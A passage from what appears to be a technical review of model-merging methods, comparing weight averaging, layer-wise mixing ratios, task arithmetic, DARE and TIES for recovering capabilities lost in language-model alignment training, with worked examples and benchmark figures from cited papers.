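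Hu and colleagues also used *SimBench* (2025), which combines 20 datasets to test how well a model predicts the spread of a group's answers. The best blend scored 20.4, compared with 7.7 for the base model and 18.2 for the assistant. They credit the improvement to restored calibration, but that can't be the whole explanation, because the base model is well calibrated and scored worst. The test probably also requires understanding the question, which the base model does poorly.

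*Not All Layers Need Tuning* (Zhang, Wang and Soh, 2026) uses plain averaging as the baseline for a more selective method, which puts a block of layers from the base model back into the assistant. Across jokes, poems and stories from three models, averaging raised diversity by 27.3% and lowered quality by 6.0%. About half of the mean diversity gain came from Qwen's jokes, where diversity more than doubled. For poems and stories, the gains ranged from 6% to 18%.

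By the formula in the paper, α was 0.15 for Llama, 0.50 for Qwen and 0.10 for Gemma. Qwen's poems and stories lost the most quality, which would be odd if the Llama and Gemma blends were almost entirely base model. The values may be the wrong way round, in which case α was 0.85 for Llama and 0.90 for Gemma.

The same experiments suggest that raising the sampling temperature works about as well as averaging on short factual questions. One prompt asked for the name of a US national park, and the score was the share of all correct answers that appeared at least once in 128 tries. Averaging raised Llama's score from 20% to 29%, while raising the assistant's temperature from 1 to 1.5 gave 33% with the same precision. The two methods tied at 12% for Qwen, and the higher temperature did better for Gemma. Combining them worked best, reaching 44% for Llama, so averaging adds some variety that temperature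 alone doesn't.

Averaging has a clearer advantage when a problem has one right answer and the model gets many attempts. If a model solves a problem with probability p, its chance of at least one success in k independent attempts is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Suppose one model solves each of two problems half the time, and another always solves the first and never the second. Both have an average pass@1 of 50%, but the first model's average pass@10 is 99.9%, while the second's is still 50%.

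Dang, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models*, fine-tuned small models on mathematics and found that pass@1 kept rising while pass@k soon began to fall. They then averaged an early fine-tuning checkpoint equally with the last one. The averaged model had a higher pass@1 than the last checkpoint and a higher pass@k than the early one. Raising the sampling temperature made outputs more varied but lowered pass@1. Both checkpoints had already been through SFT, so they were much closer together in weight space than a base model and a finished assistant are.

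Zhang and colleagues found something similar when they averaged base models with assistants and tested the results on school mathematics problems. Averaging raised Gemma's pass@64 from 26% to 44%. However, they chose problems for which the assistant's most likely answer was wrong, which gives any altered model an advantage.

Most of these scores are a poor guide to how a blend's longer replies read. Qing et al. (2026), in *The Pitfalls of Text Degeneration When Aligning LLMs Through Model Merge*, tested sixteen models with 7 to 70 billion parameters and found that merging for alignment can cause text degeneration, in which output becomes repetitive or incoherent. A blend could have this problem and still do well on MMLU-Pro, where it only has to pick an option.

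## Using different ratios for different layers

A single mixing ratio undoes the same share of alignment training in every layer, even if some layers hold most of the benefit and others most of the damage. Several methods therefore give each layer, or each group of layers, its own ratio. These methods often beat a single ratio in published tests, but most of that evidence comes from image classifiers, and each extra ratio increases the risk of overfitting.

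Suppose a network has two blocks of layers. Undoing alignment training in the first block would restore 4 points on a knowledge test and lose 1 point of instruction following. Undoing it in the second would restore 1 point and lose 4. If these effects combine linearly, averaging the whole network at α = 0.5 restores 2.5 points and loses 2.5. Undoing alignment training only in the first block restores 4 and loses 1, which is better on both measures.

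### Averaging one part at a time

Lin and colleagues looked for such differences in OpenLLaMA-3B. They divided its 26 layers into an input part (layers 1–8), a middle part (9–17) and an output part (18–26). Then they averaged one part of the RLHF model with the same part of the SFT model and left the other two unchanged. When they averaged the input part, for example, the three ratios were (α, 1, 1).

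Averaging only the input part raised both the reward and the scores on ordinary language tasks, so some of the changes preference training made to the early layers apparently reduced the reward it was meant to increase. Averaging the middle or output part gave different trade-offs. The input-part result also held for models trained with DPO and PPO, and Zephyr-7B-β showed similar trends. Lin and colleagues explain the result with their feature-diversity theory, though the theory doesn't clearly predict it.

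They next tried unequal ratios across the whole network. Starting from a ratio of 0.2, 0.3 or 0.4 everywhere, they lowered it by 0.1 in either the output part alone or both the middle and output parts. Some of these combinations beat the single-ratio curve on several benchmarks.

These combinations keep more of the preference training in the input part than elsewhere, the opposite of what the first experiment suggests. But in the first experiment, two thirds of the network was still fully aligned, while in the second, every part was already mostly the SFT model. The best ratio for one part may depend on the ratios in the others, in which case testing parts one at a time won't find the best combination.

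### Heterogeneous Model Averaging

Lin and colleagues automated the choice of ratios with a method they call Heterogeneous Model Averaging (HMA). It splits the layers into K consecutive blocks, with ratios α₁ to α_K, and solves

maximise the expected reward of the merged model, subject to (α₁ + … + α_K)/K = α and 0 ≤ α_k ≤ 1

The developer picks the mean α, and HMA decides how to distribute it. With K = 3 and α = 0.4, the three ratios must add up to 1.2:

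| α₁ | α₂ | α₃ | Mean | Allowed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.40 | Yes (plain averaging) |
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.40 | Yes |
| 0 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.40 | Yes |
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.33 | No, the mean is too low |
| 0 | 0 | 1.2 | 0.40 | No, one ratio is above 1 |

Maximising reward directly would require another round of reinforcement learning, so Lin and colleagues use a substitute:

1. Run RLHF as usual.
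2. Generate responses to the training prompts with the RLHF model, and sample about 2,000 from the 5,000 with the highest reward.
3. Adjust the K ratios by gradient descent so that the merged model gives those responses a higher probability, while holding the mean at α.

The third step trains the merged model to imitate the RLHF model. It does not reward the older skills, so without the constraint on the mean, the ratios would probably drift towards 1. HMA therefore relies on that constraint to prevent forgetting.

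The implementation notes give a formula that makes the ratios add up to α rather than average α, so at K = 3 and α = 0.4 the mean would be only 0.13. This is probably a mistake in the write-up. If the code worked that way, increasing K would reduce the RLHF model's share and presumably lower the reward, but the reward rose with K in the experiments.

### Does a fixed mean hold forgetting fixed?

Lin and colleagues keep K small (3 by default) so that forgetting stays close to that of plain averaging at the same α. They tested K = 3, 6 and 9 at means of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6. At the same mean, a larger K gave a higher reward and lower reading comprehension. The trade-off curve got slightly worse as K grew but stayed above the curve for plain averaging.

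They attribute the decline to overfitting, which is plausible, since more ratios make it easier to fit the 2,000 responses while doing worse on everything else. But the drop in reading comprehension also shows that keeping the mean ratio constant does not keep forgetting constant.

Sets of layer ratios with the same mean can lose different amounts of capability. Suppose keeping all of the preference training in block 1 lowers reading comprehension by 1 point, in block 2 by 2 points, and in block 3 by 6. If these losses add up and scale with the fraction of the training kept, a ratio of 0.4 in every block loses 0.4 + 0.8 + 2.4 = 3.6 points. Ratios of (1, 0.2, 0) lose 1.4 points and ratios of (0, 0.2, 1) lose 6.4, though both also average 0.4. The mean would determine the loss only if every block did equal damage.

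The robot policy that Aissi and colleagues merged with PaliGemma is a more extreme example. The merge with learned ratios succeeded, and it was closer to the robot policy than to PaliGemma in every layer. The plain averages at α = 0.7 and 0.9 were also closer to the robot policy in every layer, but they mostly failed. Which layers keep the training can therefore matter more than how much of it the merge keeps overall.

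An HMA model at α = 0.2 may therefore have forgotten more than a plain average at 0.2. This doesn't invalidate HMA's results, because Lin and colleagues compare whole curves of reward against the older skills.

A more direct constraint would limit the loss on a sample of the older tasks, but the sample has to cover everything worth preserving. Lin and colleagues tried something close to this. They learned 26 separate ratios from labelled reading comprehension questions, and the resulting models did poorly on commonsense questions.

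### How large the gains are

Lin and colleagues also applied HMA at α = 0.2 to two released models, Zephyr-7B-β and Zephyr-7B-Gemma. The win rate is from AlpacaEval 2.0. Each cell gives the score of the released model, then the score after HMA:

| Model | Win rate (%) | Reading (F1) | Commonsense (%) | Translation (overlap score) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B-β | 8.10 / 9.32 | 37.47 / 38.93 | 66.34 / 66.55 | 36.55 / 37.23 |
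| Zephyr-7B-Gemma | 11.3 / 11.5 | 41.15 / 42.45 | 66.3 / 66.4 | 38.09 / 38.71 |

All eight scores rose, which is encouraging, but the gains are small. Reading comprehension improved by 1.3 to 1.5 points and translation by less than one point, while commonsense scores hardly changed. If the judging is as noisy as in the Qwen team's tests, where the difference between two scores had a standard deviation of about 0.7 points, the 1.22-point gain for Zephyr-7B-β is some evidence of a real improvement, but the 0.2-point gain for Zephyr-7B-Gemma is indistinguishable from noise.

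It is more surprising that the win rate did not fall, since these models keep only about a fifth of the change from preference training. But they were compared with the unaveraged models, so we can't tell from this result whether separate ratios helped. Plain averaging at α = 0.2 might have done as well. The evidence for separate ratios comes from the plotted curves, where HMA did better than plain averaging on both OpenLLaMA-3B and Zephyr-7B-β.

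### Scaling by depth

A simpler approach sets the ratios by a formula. Wang, Favero and colleagues (2024), in *LiNeS*, keep less of the fine-tuning in early layers and more in later ones, on the theory that early layers hold general features and later layers hold features specific to the task. For a network with L layers, the ratio in layer ℓ is

α_ℓ = γ + (1 − γ)·(ℓ − 1)/(L − 1)

With five layers and γ = 0.2, the ratios are 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1. The schedule depends on only one number, so tuning it takes as little work as tuning plain averaging.

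Wang and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP ViT-B/32 on eight image tasks, one at a time, and tested each model on its own task and on the other seven. Fine-tuning raised average accuracy from 48.3% to 90.5% on the model's own task but lowered it from 48.3% to 38.0% on the others. LiNeS restored accuracy on the other tasks to 48.0% and left it at 90.3% on the model's own task. They took both kinds of task into account when choosing γ, so these results show what is possible when a developer knows which skills to protect.

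Reversing the schedule, so that it shrinks the changes in the later layers instead, lowered accuracy on both the model's own task and the others. The reversed schedule has the same mean ratio, so this is further evidence that the mean alone does not determine forgetting.

LiNeS also improved on WiSE-FT. Wang and colleagues took 70 versions of CLIP fine-tuned on ImageNet and multiplied the fine-tuning changes by a factor that rose from 0.5 in the first layer to 1 in the last. They then interpolated each model with the original, as in WiSE-FT. On average, the resulting curves were better than those from plain interpolation on all five distribution shifts.

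There is less evidence for aligned language models. Wang and colleagues merged two versions of Llama 2 7B, trained by RLHF on different rewards for summarising Reddit posts, and LiNeS improved both rewards. But here they multiplied the weight changes by a factor that rose from 1 in the first layer to 2 in the last, so they amplified the later layers without shrinking the early ones. They compared this with an unamplified merge but report no test of scaling every layer by 1.5, which might have produced the same gain.

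### Learning ratios from unlabelled data

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *AdaMerging*, let the data choose a ratio for each layer. They were combining several specialist models, each with its own task vector, so the weights in layer ℓ are

θ_ℓ = θ₀,ℓ + Σ_k α_k,ℓ·τ_k,ℓ

where k runs over the specialists. With a single specialist, this is ordinary averaging with a separate ratio in each layer.

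To learn the ratios without labels, AdaMerging minimises the entropy of the merged model's predictions:

H = −Σ_c p_c·log p_c

Here p_c is the probability the model gives to class c. Entropy is high when the prediction is uncertain. Probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5 give an entropy of 0.69, while 0.9 and 0.1 give 0.33. On the eight image tasks, predictions with lower entropy tended to have lower loss (rank correlation 0.87).

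With one ratio for all eight specialists, the merged ViT-B/32 model averaged 69.1% accuracy. Learning one ratio per specialist raised this to 71.1%, and learning one per specialist per layer raised it to 80.1%. Most of the gain came from using different ratios for different layers. The learned ratios were generally smaller in early layers, much like the schedule in LiNeS.

AdaMerging learns from the unlabelled test images, which gives it an advantage over methods that never use them. Confident predictions can also be wrong. On test images with random specks added, AdaMerging had higher average accuracy over four tasks than a single ratio did, but its accuracy on satellite images was only 30.8%, compared with 49.1% for the single ratio.

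The entropy objective rewards confidence, so it seems poorly suited to undoing alignment training. Instruction tuning already makes models overconfident on exam questions, and the objective would tend to favour the overconfident model. It would also favour repetitive answers to open-ended prompts, where variety is wanted.

*LARV* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) scores each layer from the weights alone, without using any data. It then multiplies the merged changes by 0.5 in the lowest-scoring third of the layers, 1 in the middle third and 1.5 in the highest-scoring third. A layer scores higher if it is deeper or if its changes are concentrated in a few directions, and lower if its changes interfere with the original weights.

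These three methods share a benchmark, which makes a rough comparison possible. The scores are average accuracy for a ViT-B/32 model merged from the eight specialists, first with one ratio for all layers and then with layer-wise ratios:

| Method | What sets the ratios | One ratio | Layer-wise |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiNeS | Depth and one tuned number | 69.7 | 74.2 |
| LARV | Depth and the weights | 67.6 | 74.7 |
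| AdaMerging | Entropy on unlabelled images | 69.1 | 80.1 |

Depth accounts for most of LARV's gain. In a test with TIES, a merging method that removes conflicting changes, accuracy was 71.9% with uniform scaling, 75.1% with a score based only on depth, and 75.9% with the full score. The paper reports the better of two versions of the method for each merge, so some of the remaining 0.8 points could come from this selection.

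### Searching for ratios

If the goal is a score with no usable gradient, such as the number of correct answers, a developer can search for ratios by trial and error. *If You Can't Use Them, Recycle Them* (2024) sets merge weights with a common search algorithm, the covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy (CMA-ES). CMA-ES draws a batch of candidate settings from a bell-shaped distribution and evaluates each merged model. It then moves the distribution towards the best candidates, adjusts its width and shape, and draws again.

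*Evolutionary Optimization of Model Merging Recipes* (Akiba, Shing and colleagues, 2024) used CMA-ES to merge a Japanese language model with two English mathematics models. The merged model solved 52.0% of 250 mathematics problems in Japanese, compared with 30.0% for the best of the original models and 35.2% for a merge with standard settings. The search tried 1,000 settings on a separate set of 1,069 problems, which required generating more than a million answers.

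The researchers also tried separate settings for different groups of layers but saw no notable improvement, which they attribute to having too little data. Their final model therefore used two numbers for each original model and kept them the same in every layer. The work's best-known result shows the value of searching for good settings rather than varying them by layer, although people often cite the work in support of layer-wise merging.

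Bayesian optimisation can reduce the computation needed, because it uses the results so far to predict which setting is worth trying next. According to *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026), it produces competitive merges with far fewer evaluations than evolutionary search, particularly when the only choices are mixing ratios.

Newer methods are designed to limit the number of ratios. *Expert Merging* (2025) learns ratios for each layer by matching the specialist models' internal activations and output scores. Giving extra ratios to the most important layers improved the average score by 1.28 points on a Mistral language model and by about 0.3 on two image-and-text models. Giving extra ratios to every layer made all three worse, much as a larger K did in HMA.

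*QA-Merging* (2026) sets a separate ratio for each weight, but only in selected layers. It merges models with different reasoning styles. On hard questions, it trains the ratios to bring the merged model's activations closer to those of the model that reasons at length.

### Which layers carry alignment changes

Studies of aligned language models disagree about where the important changes are. Chaudhury (2025), in *Alignment is Localized*, copied activations between the base and preference-tuned versions of Llama-3.2-1B, one layer at a time, to see which layers affected the model's behaviour. The middle layers had the most influence, and the early and late layers had little. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that when an aligned model was trained on insecure code, its activations began to drift back towards the base model's in the middle layers.

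*Massive Supervised Fine-tuning Experiments Reveal How Data, Layer, and Training Factors Shape* (2025) points to similar layers. Across many fine-tuned models, accuracy gains correlated most strongly with the amount of weight change about 60% of the way through the network. This correlation doesn't show that those changes caused the gains.

*Flexible Realignment of Language Models* (2025) instead found that the early layers matter most for preference learning. Training only the bottom layers of Llama 3.1 8B improved alignment substantially, while training only the top layers did little. This result is hard to reconcile with LiNeS's premise that later layers hold most of what a model learns from fine-tuning.

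These findings may be compatible, because the experiments measure different things. A weight change in layer 5 alters the activations in every later layer, so a model could learn a behaviour through its early weights and show it most clearly in the activations of its middle layers. Training only a few layers shows whether a model can learn a behaviour there, but ordinary training might change other layers instead.

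For averaging, the question is which weight changes a developer can undo without losing the benefit. In the part-by-part test on OpenLLaMA-3B, these were the changes to the input layers. LiNeS also shrinks the changes to those layers, but a developer with a different model should repeat the test before relying on this result.

### Whether good ratios transfer

Searching for good ratios on a small model and reusing them on a larger one would save a lot of computation. In *αTransfer*, Huang, Tam and colleagues (2026) tested this by merging specialists within several model families. They first checked whether settings that worked well on a small model also worked well on a large one. The rank correlation was 0.90 between Qwen3 models with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters, and between 0.58 and 0.84 for three pairs of image models.

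Applying a small model's layer-wise ratios to a larger model takes an extra step because the larger model usually has more layers. Huang and colleagues match layers by relative depth. If the small model has 12 blocks and the large one has 24, blocks 9 and 10 of the large model both use the ratios from block 5 of the small one.

With AdaMerging, applying ratios learned on CLIP ViT-B/16 to the larger ViT-L/14 gave an average accuracy of 81.2%, slightly better than the 80.6% from ratios learned on ViT-L/14 itself. Ratios learned on ViT-B/32 gave only 77.9%. The two smaller models are almost the same size, but ViT-B/32 divides images into larger patches, so how well ratios transfer can depend on more than model size.

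The language-model tests used a single ratio for the whole network. The ratio from the 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 model scored 76.0% on the 4-billion-parameter model, matching the best result from a direct search, but fell 1.8 points short of the direct search on the 1.7-billion-parameter model. All of these merges combined specialists in different tasks, so they don't show whether layer-wise ratios that work between one language model's SFT and RLHF versions also work for another model. For now, a developer should treat borrowed ratios as a starting point for a search.

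## Adding, trimming and combining task vectors

A mixing ratio, whether for a whole network or a single layer, only controls how much of a training run to keep. With task vectors, a developer can also add the vectors from two training runs, subtract one, or apply one to a different model. Several popular methods edit the vectors before combining them, but in the broadest recent comparison, most of those edits did no better than plain averaging.

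### Task arithmetic

Ilharco and colleagues tested three operations. Each one adds λ·τ_new to a model's weights, where λ is a scaling factor chosen on held-out data:

| Operation | τ_new | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | τ_A + τ_B | Give one model both skills |
| Negation | −τ_A | Remove a skill or habit |
| Analogy | τ_C + (τ_B − τ_A) | Improve a task D that has little data, where A is to B as C is to D |

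For addition, they used versions of CLIP, each fine-tuned on one of eight image tasks. Models built from two of the vectors kept 98.9% of the fine-tuned models' accuracy on average, and the best model built from all eight kept 91.2%. The gains were much smaller for text. For each of four classification tasks, they searched 427 public models for a vector that would improve an already fine-tuned model, and the average score rose only from 78.1 to 78.6.

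Negation, or subtracting a task's vector, lowered CLIP ViT-L/14's accuracy on that task from 64.8% to 19.0%, averaged over the eight tasks, but lowered ImageNet accuracy only from 75.5% to 72.9%. A random vector of the same size lowered ImageNet accuracy by the same amount but left accuracy on the target tasks at 60.9%, so the forgetting depends on the vector's direction and not just its size.

They also fine-tuned GPT-2 Large, an early OpenAI language model, on toxic comments, then subtracted the resulting vector from the original model. The share of toxic outputs fell from 4.8% to 0.8%, while perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from 16.4 to 16.9. Fine-tuning on non-toxic comments did worse on both measures (1.8% and 17.2).

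Task vectors can also be combined by analogy. Adding the vector for sketches of dogs to the difference between the vectors for photographs of lions and photographs of dogs can give a vector for sketches of lions. Analogies like this raised accuracy by 3.4 points over the pretrained model, about as much as training on a hundred labelled images would.

Ilharco and colleagues found that vectors from different tasks are usually close to orthogonal (at right angles), except when the tasks are related, such as two that both involve reading digits. They suggest that this near-orthogonality is why adding the vectors causes so little interference. The survey *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* also treats near-orthogonality as critical for addition, but warns that a network's output is a highly nonlinear function of its weights.

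Orthogonal task vectors can still interfere with each other, as in the earlier two-weight network whose output is 1.0 × 2.0 = 2.0. Adding (0.4, 0) to the weights raises the output by 0.8, and adding (0, −1.0) lowers it by 1.0. These vectors are orthogonal. If they didn't interfere, adding both would give 1.8, but the actual output is 1.4 × 1.0 = 1.4.

### From one vector to two

Interpolating towards the earlier model is task arithmetic with a single vector, scaled by α. *Improving Instruct Models for Free*, by Irsoy, Cheng and colleagues, calls this partial adaptation. They scale down the weight changes from instruction tuning because it can weaken a model's ability to learn from examples in the prompt.

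With one vector, every available model lies on a line, and moving along it changes everything the training did at once. A second vector turns the line into a plane:

θ = θ₀ + a·τ_align + b·τ_skill

A developer can now leave a at 1, keeping all of the alignment training, and use b to add a skill that the aligned model lacks. This requires another model fine-tuned from the same starting weights. τ_skill adds what that model learned in fine-tuning, whereas interpolation recovers skills from the base model.

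*Language Models are Super Mario* (Yu, Yu and colleagues, 2023), for example, combined WizardLM-13B, an instruction-following model, with WizardMath-13B, a mathematics model. Both started from Llama 2. WizardLM alone solved 2.2% of the school mathematics problems in GSM8K, while the combined model solved 66.3%, slightly more than WizardMath. Compared with WizardLM, the combined model's win rate on AlpacaEval hardly changed (67.0%, from 67.2%), but its score on HumanEval, a programming test, fell from 36.6% to 28.7%. WizardLM's GSM8K score is so low that the model may have been failing to present its answers in the expected form, in which case part of the gain came from correct formatting.

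### DARE: dropping changes at random

Yu and colleagues also found that most of the weight changes in a task vector are unnecessary. Their method, DARE (drop and rescale), sets each entry of the vector to zero with probability p and divides the remaining entries by 1 − p.

Suppose fine-tuning raised a weight by 0.002 and the drop rate p is 0.9. DARE resets the weight to its original value nine times out of ten, and sets it to 0.02 above that value the rest of the time. The average change is 0.1 × 0.02 = 0.002, the same as before.

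Each weight is then badly wrong in either case, but each of a layer's outputs is a sum of thousands of weights multiplied by inputs, so the errors partly cancel. If 4,096 weight changes contribute equally to a sum, dropping 90% of them and rescaling the rest typically changes their total by about 5%, and dropping 99% changes it by about 16%. Real contributions have mixed signs, which makes the relative error larger. *A Unified View of Delta Parameter Editing in Post-Trained Large-Scale Models* (2024) uses the same law-of-large-numbers argument to explain why DARE leaves the loss nearly unchanged.

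In the experiments, dropping 90% of the changes made little difference to the fine-tuned models. WizardMath-70B still did well with 99% dropped, although the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions failed at that level. Rescaling was essential. With 90% dropped, the internal representations of WizardMath-7B had a cosine similarity with the originals of more than 0.95 with rescaling, but only about 0.68 without it.

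DARE is a poor remedy for an alignment tax when used alone, because it is designed to reproduce the fine-tuned model, including whatever that model has lost. Dropping without rescaling moves the model back towards its starting point, because the average change is then (1 − p)·τ, but this is interpolation at α = 1 − p with added noise.

DARE also works only when the weight changes are small. In the 13-billion-parameter models fine-tuned directly from Llama 2, most changes were below 0.002. WizardCoder-Python-13B was fine-tuned from Code Llama, which is Llama 2 with a further 500 billion tokens of code training. Its changes relative to Llama 2 often exceeded 0.01, and dropping just 10% of its changes cut its HumanEval score from 63.4% to zero.

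DARE is intended to thin out several vectors before they are added, so that fewer changes conflict, but the benefit of doing this is modest. On language-understanding tasks, DARE changed the average scores of five merging methods by −0.03 to +0.84 points. When Yu and colleagues added the instruction, mathematics and coding vectors, DARE raised HumanEval from 18.3% to 23.2% but lowered GSM8K from 58.5% to 56.5%.

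### TIES: resolving disagreements

Averaging several task vectors can shrink important changes. If one model needs a weight to rise and another barely uses it, the average halves the rise. If the two models moved it in opposite directions, the changes may cancel. Yadav, Tam and colleagues (2023), in *TIES-Merging*, address both problems in three steps:

1. Trim: in each vector, keep the k% of entries with the largest absolute values and set the rest to zero.
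2. Elect a sign: for each weight, add up the trimmed entries and take the sign of the total.
3. Merge: average only the nonzero entries that have the elected sign.

The merged vector, multiplied by a scaling factor λ, then goes onto the starting weights. Here is the procedure for two vectors with three entries each, keeping the two largest:

| | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First vector | 0.5 | −0.2 | 0.05 |
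| Second vector | −0.3 | −0.4 | 0.1 |
| First, trimmed | 0.5 | −0.2 | 0 |
| Second, trimmed | −0.3 | −0.4 | 0 |
| Sum of trimmed entries | 0.2 | −0.6 | 0 |
| TIES result | 0.5 | −0.3 | 0 |
| Plain average | 0.1 | −0.3 | 0.075 |

The two methods give the same result for the second weight, where both vectors have the same sign. For the first weight, averaging nearly cancels the change, while TIES keeps the first model's 0.5 and discards the second model's −0.3.

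Two experiments support this design. Keeping only the largest 20% of entries in a task vector barely changed average performance on eleven tasks. Reversing the signs of those entries ruined performance, while reversing the signs of the other 80% had little effect.

The main results are average scores on seven language tasks for the T5 models and eight image tasks for the ViT models, with settings tuned on validation data:

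| Model | Separate specialists | Task arithmetic | TIES |
|---|---|---|---|
| T5-base | 82.8 | 73.2 | 73.9 |
| T5-large | 88.8 | 73.3 | 76.9 |
| ViT-B/32 | 90.5 | 70.1 | 73.6 |
| ViT-L/14 | 94.2 | 84.5 | 86.0 |

TIES outperformed the other methods in every comparison, but it closed only a small part of the gap to the specialists. In an ablation on T5-base, fixing λ at 1 instead of tuning it lowered performance by 2.5 points, more than removing any one of the three steps. The advantage over task arithmetic depended on merging many vectors, since both methods lost almost no performance with only two.

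Someone recovering an alignment tax often has only one vector, the difference between the earlier and later models, so there are no sign conflicts to resolve. *Training-Free Mitigation of Language Reasoning Degradation After Multimodal Instruction Tuning* (2024) notes that TIES therefore reduces to trimming and scaling in its merge of a vision-language model with a language model. Trimming alone changes behaviour little, so the result depends mostly on the scaling factor, as in ordinary interpolation. This is probably why Hu and colleagues got almost the same results from DARE-TIES as from plain averaging when they blended Gemma with its base model.

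### Splitting the instruction data

In *Disperse-Then-Merge*, Fu, Cai and colleagues (2024) use several vectors to prevent an alignment tax rather than repair it afterwards. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on a collection of about 326,000 instructions and found that scores on knowledge and reasoning tests rose at first, then fell as the amount of data grew. Neither filtering out low-quality examples nor mixing in an equal amount of pretraining text stopped the decline.

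They suspected that the model was learning quirks of the dataset. To check, they divided the reduction in loss on the training examples by the reduction on held-out ones at each stage of training. This ratio rose from near 1 to almost 20, so late in training the model was mostly learning things that didn't carry over to new instructions.

Their remedy is to split the data randomly into four parts, fine-tune a separate copy of the base model on each, and average the four copies. All four should learn to follow instructions, but each should pick up different quirks, which averaging dilutes. Some of the results for the base model, ordinary SFT and the averaged model are listed below. BBH is the collection of hard reasoning tasks mentioned earlier.

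| Base model | MMLU | BBH | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 46.0 / 49.7 / 50.4 | 39.4 / 42.8 / 44.5 | 13.6 / 18.5 / 20.6 |
| Mistral-7B | 62.6 / 62.0 / 62.6 | 56.1 / 59.6 / 60.9 | 40.0 / 38.5 / 43.5 |
| Baichuan-2-7B | 54.3 / 52.2 / 53.9 | 34.8 / 40.5 / 42.4 | 21.2 / 25.6 / 26.5 |

The averaged model beat ordinary SFT on all nine benchmarks for all three base models. On Llama, it also raised the MT-Bench score for instruction following from 4.86 to 5.19.

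Much of this isn't recovery of lost capability, though. Ordinary SFT improved Llama on all nine benchmarks compared with the base model, so for Llama, Fu and colleagues use "alignment tax" to mean a decline from a peak during training. Baichuan's MMLU score is a clearer case of lost capability, since SFT lowered it by 2.15 points and splitting the data avoided 1.74 of them.

The average may also help because it stays closer to the base model. The average of four orthogonal vectors of equal length is half as long as each one. These vectors come from similar data, so they should overlap and their average should shrink less, but some shrinkage is likely. Fu and colleagues compared their method with seven others but did not include interpolation between the ordinary SFT model and the base, so it is hard to say how much of the gain comes from splitting the data.

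More elaborate merging methods didn't help. TIES scored lower than plain averaging on eight of the nine benchmarks and tied on the other, and DARE scored lower on seven. Grouping the instructions by topic was no better than splitting them at random.

### Moving instruction tuning to another model

A related problem comes up when a developer wants to teach an assistant something new. According to Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Shadow-FT*, fine-tuning an instruction-tuned model directly often brings little improvement and can make it worse. They point out that the weights of Llama 3.1 8B and its instruction-tuned version differ by less than 2% on average. Their method fine-tunes the base model instead, then adds the resulting task vector to the assistant:

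θ_new = θ_instruct + (θ_base, tuned − θ_base)

Ruan, Du and colleagues' *GIFT* uses the assistant earlier, during training. It trains a LoRA adapter on the base model, guided by the assistant's confidence in each token, and then merges the adapter into the assistant.

The same sum has a second reading. Moving the terms around gives

θ_new = θ_base, tuned + (θ_instruct − θ_base)

which takes an updated base model and adds the original instruction-tuning vector. Researchers have used this version, under names such as chat vector and Param∆, to turn a newer or further-trained base model into an assistant without repeating the alignment training. The two versions produce identical weights, so they share the same weakness: the instruction-tuning vector has to work in a place where nobody trained it.

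Adding a fine-tuning vector from one model to another can work surprisingly well when the models are closely related. In *Efficient Model Development through Fine-tuning Transfer*, Lin, Balasubramanian and colleagues added the fine-tuning vector from Llama 3.0 8B to the base version of Llama 3.1 8B. Accuracy rose by 46.9% on IFEval and 15.7% on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, and the resulting model surpassed Meta's own Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. A developer could therefore continue pretraining a base model and then add an existing fine-tuning vector, instead of continuing pretraining on the assistant and then trying to repair its lost skills.

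Task vectors can also be scaled down before they are added. *Soro* (2026), a chatbot for Tajik, was built by continued pretraining and then instruction tuning in Tajik. To recover general skills, its developers averaged the result with Google's instruction-tuned Gemma 3, and found that about 80% Soro and 20% Gemma worked best for both model sizes. Relative to any common base, this average adds 0.8 of Soro's vector and 0.2 of Gemma's, so recovering the general skills means scaling down the changes from Tajik training by a fifth.

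### Whether the elaborate methods pay

The results for DARE and TIES come mostly from merging models fine-tuned for clearly separate tasks. Public collections of fine-tuned models are less neatly divided by task. Hitit, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models*, took four Llama and Qwen models with 3 to 8 billion parameters and collected twelve public fine-tunes of each, including models for medicine, finance, coding and Italian. They merged random subsets with six methods, which did not include DARE, and scored the results on 16 benchmarks.

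TIES and task arithmetic work as described above. Model Stock averages the fine-tuned models, then moves the average back towards the starting model, moving it further when the task vectors differ more in direction. The other three methods break each layer's change into independent directions of different strengths. TSV-Merge keeps the strongest directions from each model and removes the overlap between them. Iso-C gives all directions of the combined change equal strength. Subspace Boosting strengthens only the weaker directions and is added to another method.

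These are the mean changes in accuracy, in points, compared with the starting model:

| Method | 2 models merged | 12 models merged |
|---|---|---|
| Task arithmetic | −0.02 | +1.02 |
| Task arithmetic with Subspace Boosting | −4.52 | +1.07 |
| TIES | +0.11 | +0.13 |
| TIES with Subspace Boosting | +0.06 | +0.36 |
| Model Stock | +0.02 | +0.13 |
| TSV-Merge | −1.41 | −2.36 |
| Iso-C | −0.47 | −5.36 |

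Task arithmetic was the only method that reliably produced more than a trivial gain. With six or more models, all its merges beat the starting model. Subspace Boosting was slightly ahead with twelve models but severely degraded performance with two.

The winning method, task arithmetic, was in this case a plain average of the fine-tuned models, because the merging software divided the sum of the task vectors by their number. The vectors were nearly orthogonal, and the average of twelve orthogonal vectors of equal length is 29% as long as each one. All the merges therefore stayed close to the starting model. When Hitit and colleagues turned off the division, accuracy fell quickly as they increased λ.

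Near-orthogonality also explains why Model Stock barely did anything. Its formula sets the share of the averaged models to

t = N·cos θ / (1 + (N − 1)·cos θ)

where N is the number of models and θ the typical angle between their vectors. With twelve models and a cosine of 0.01, t is about 0.11, so the merged model is 89% starting model.

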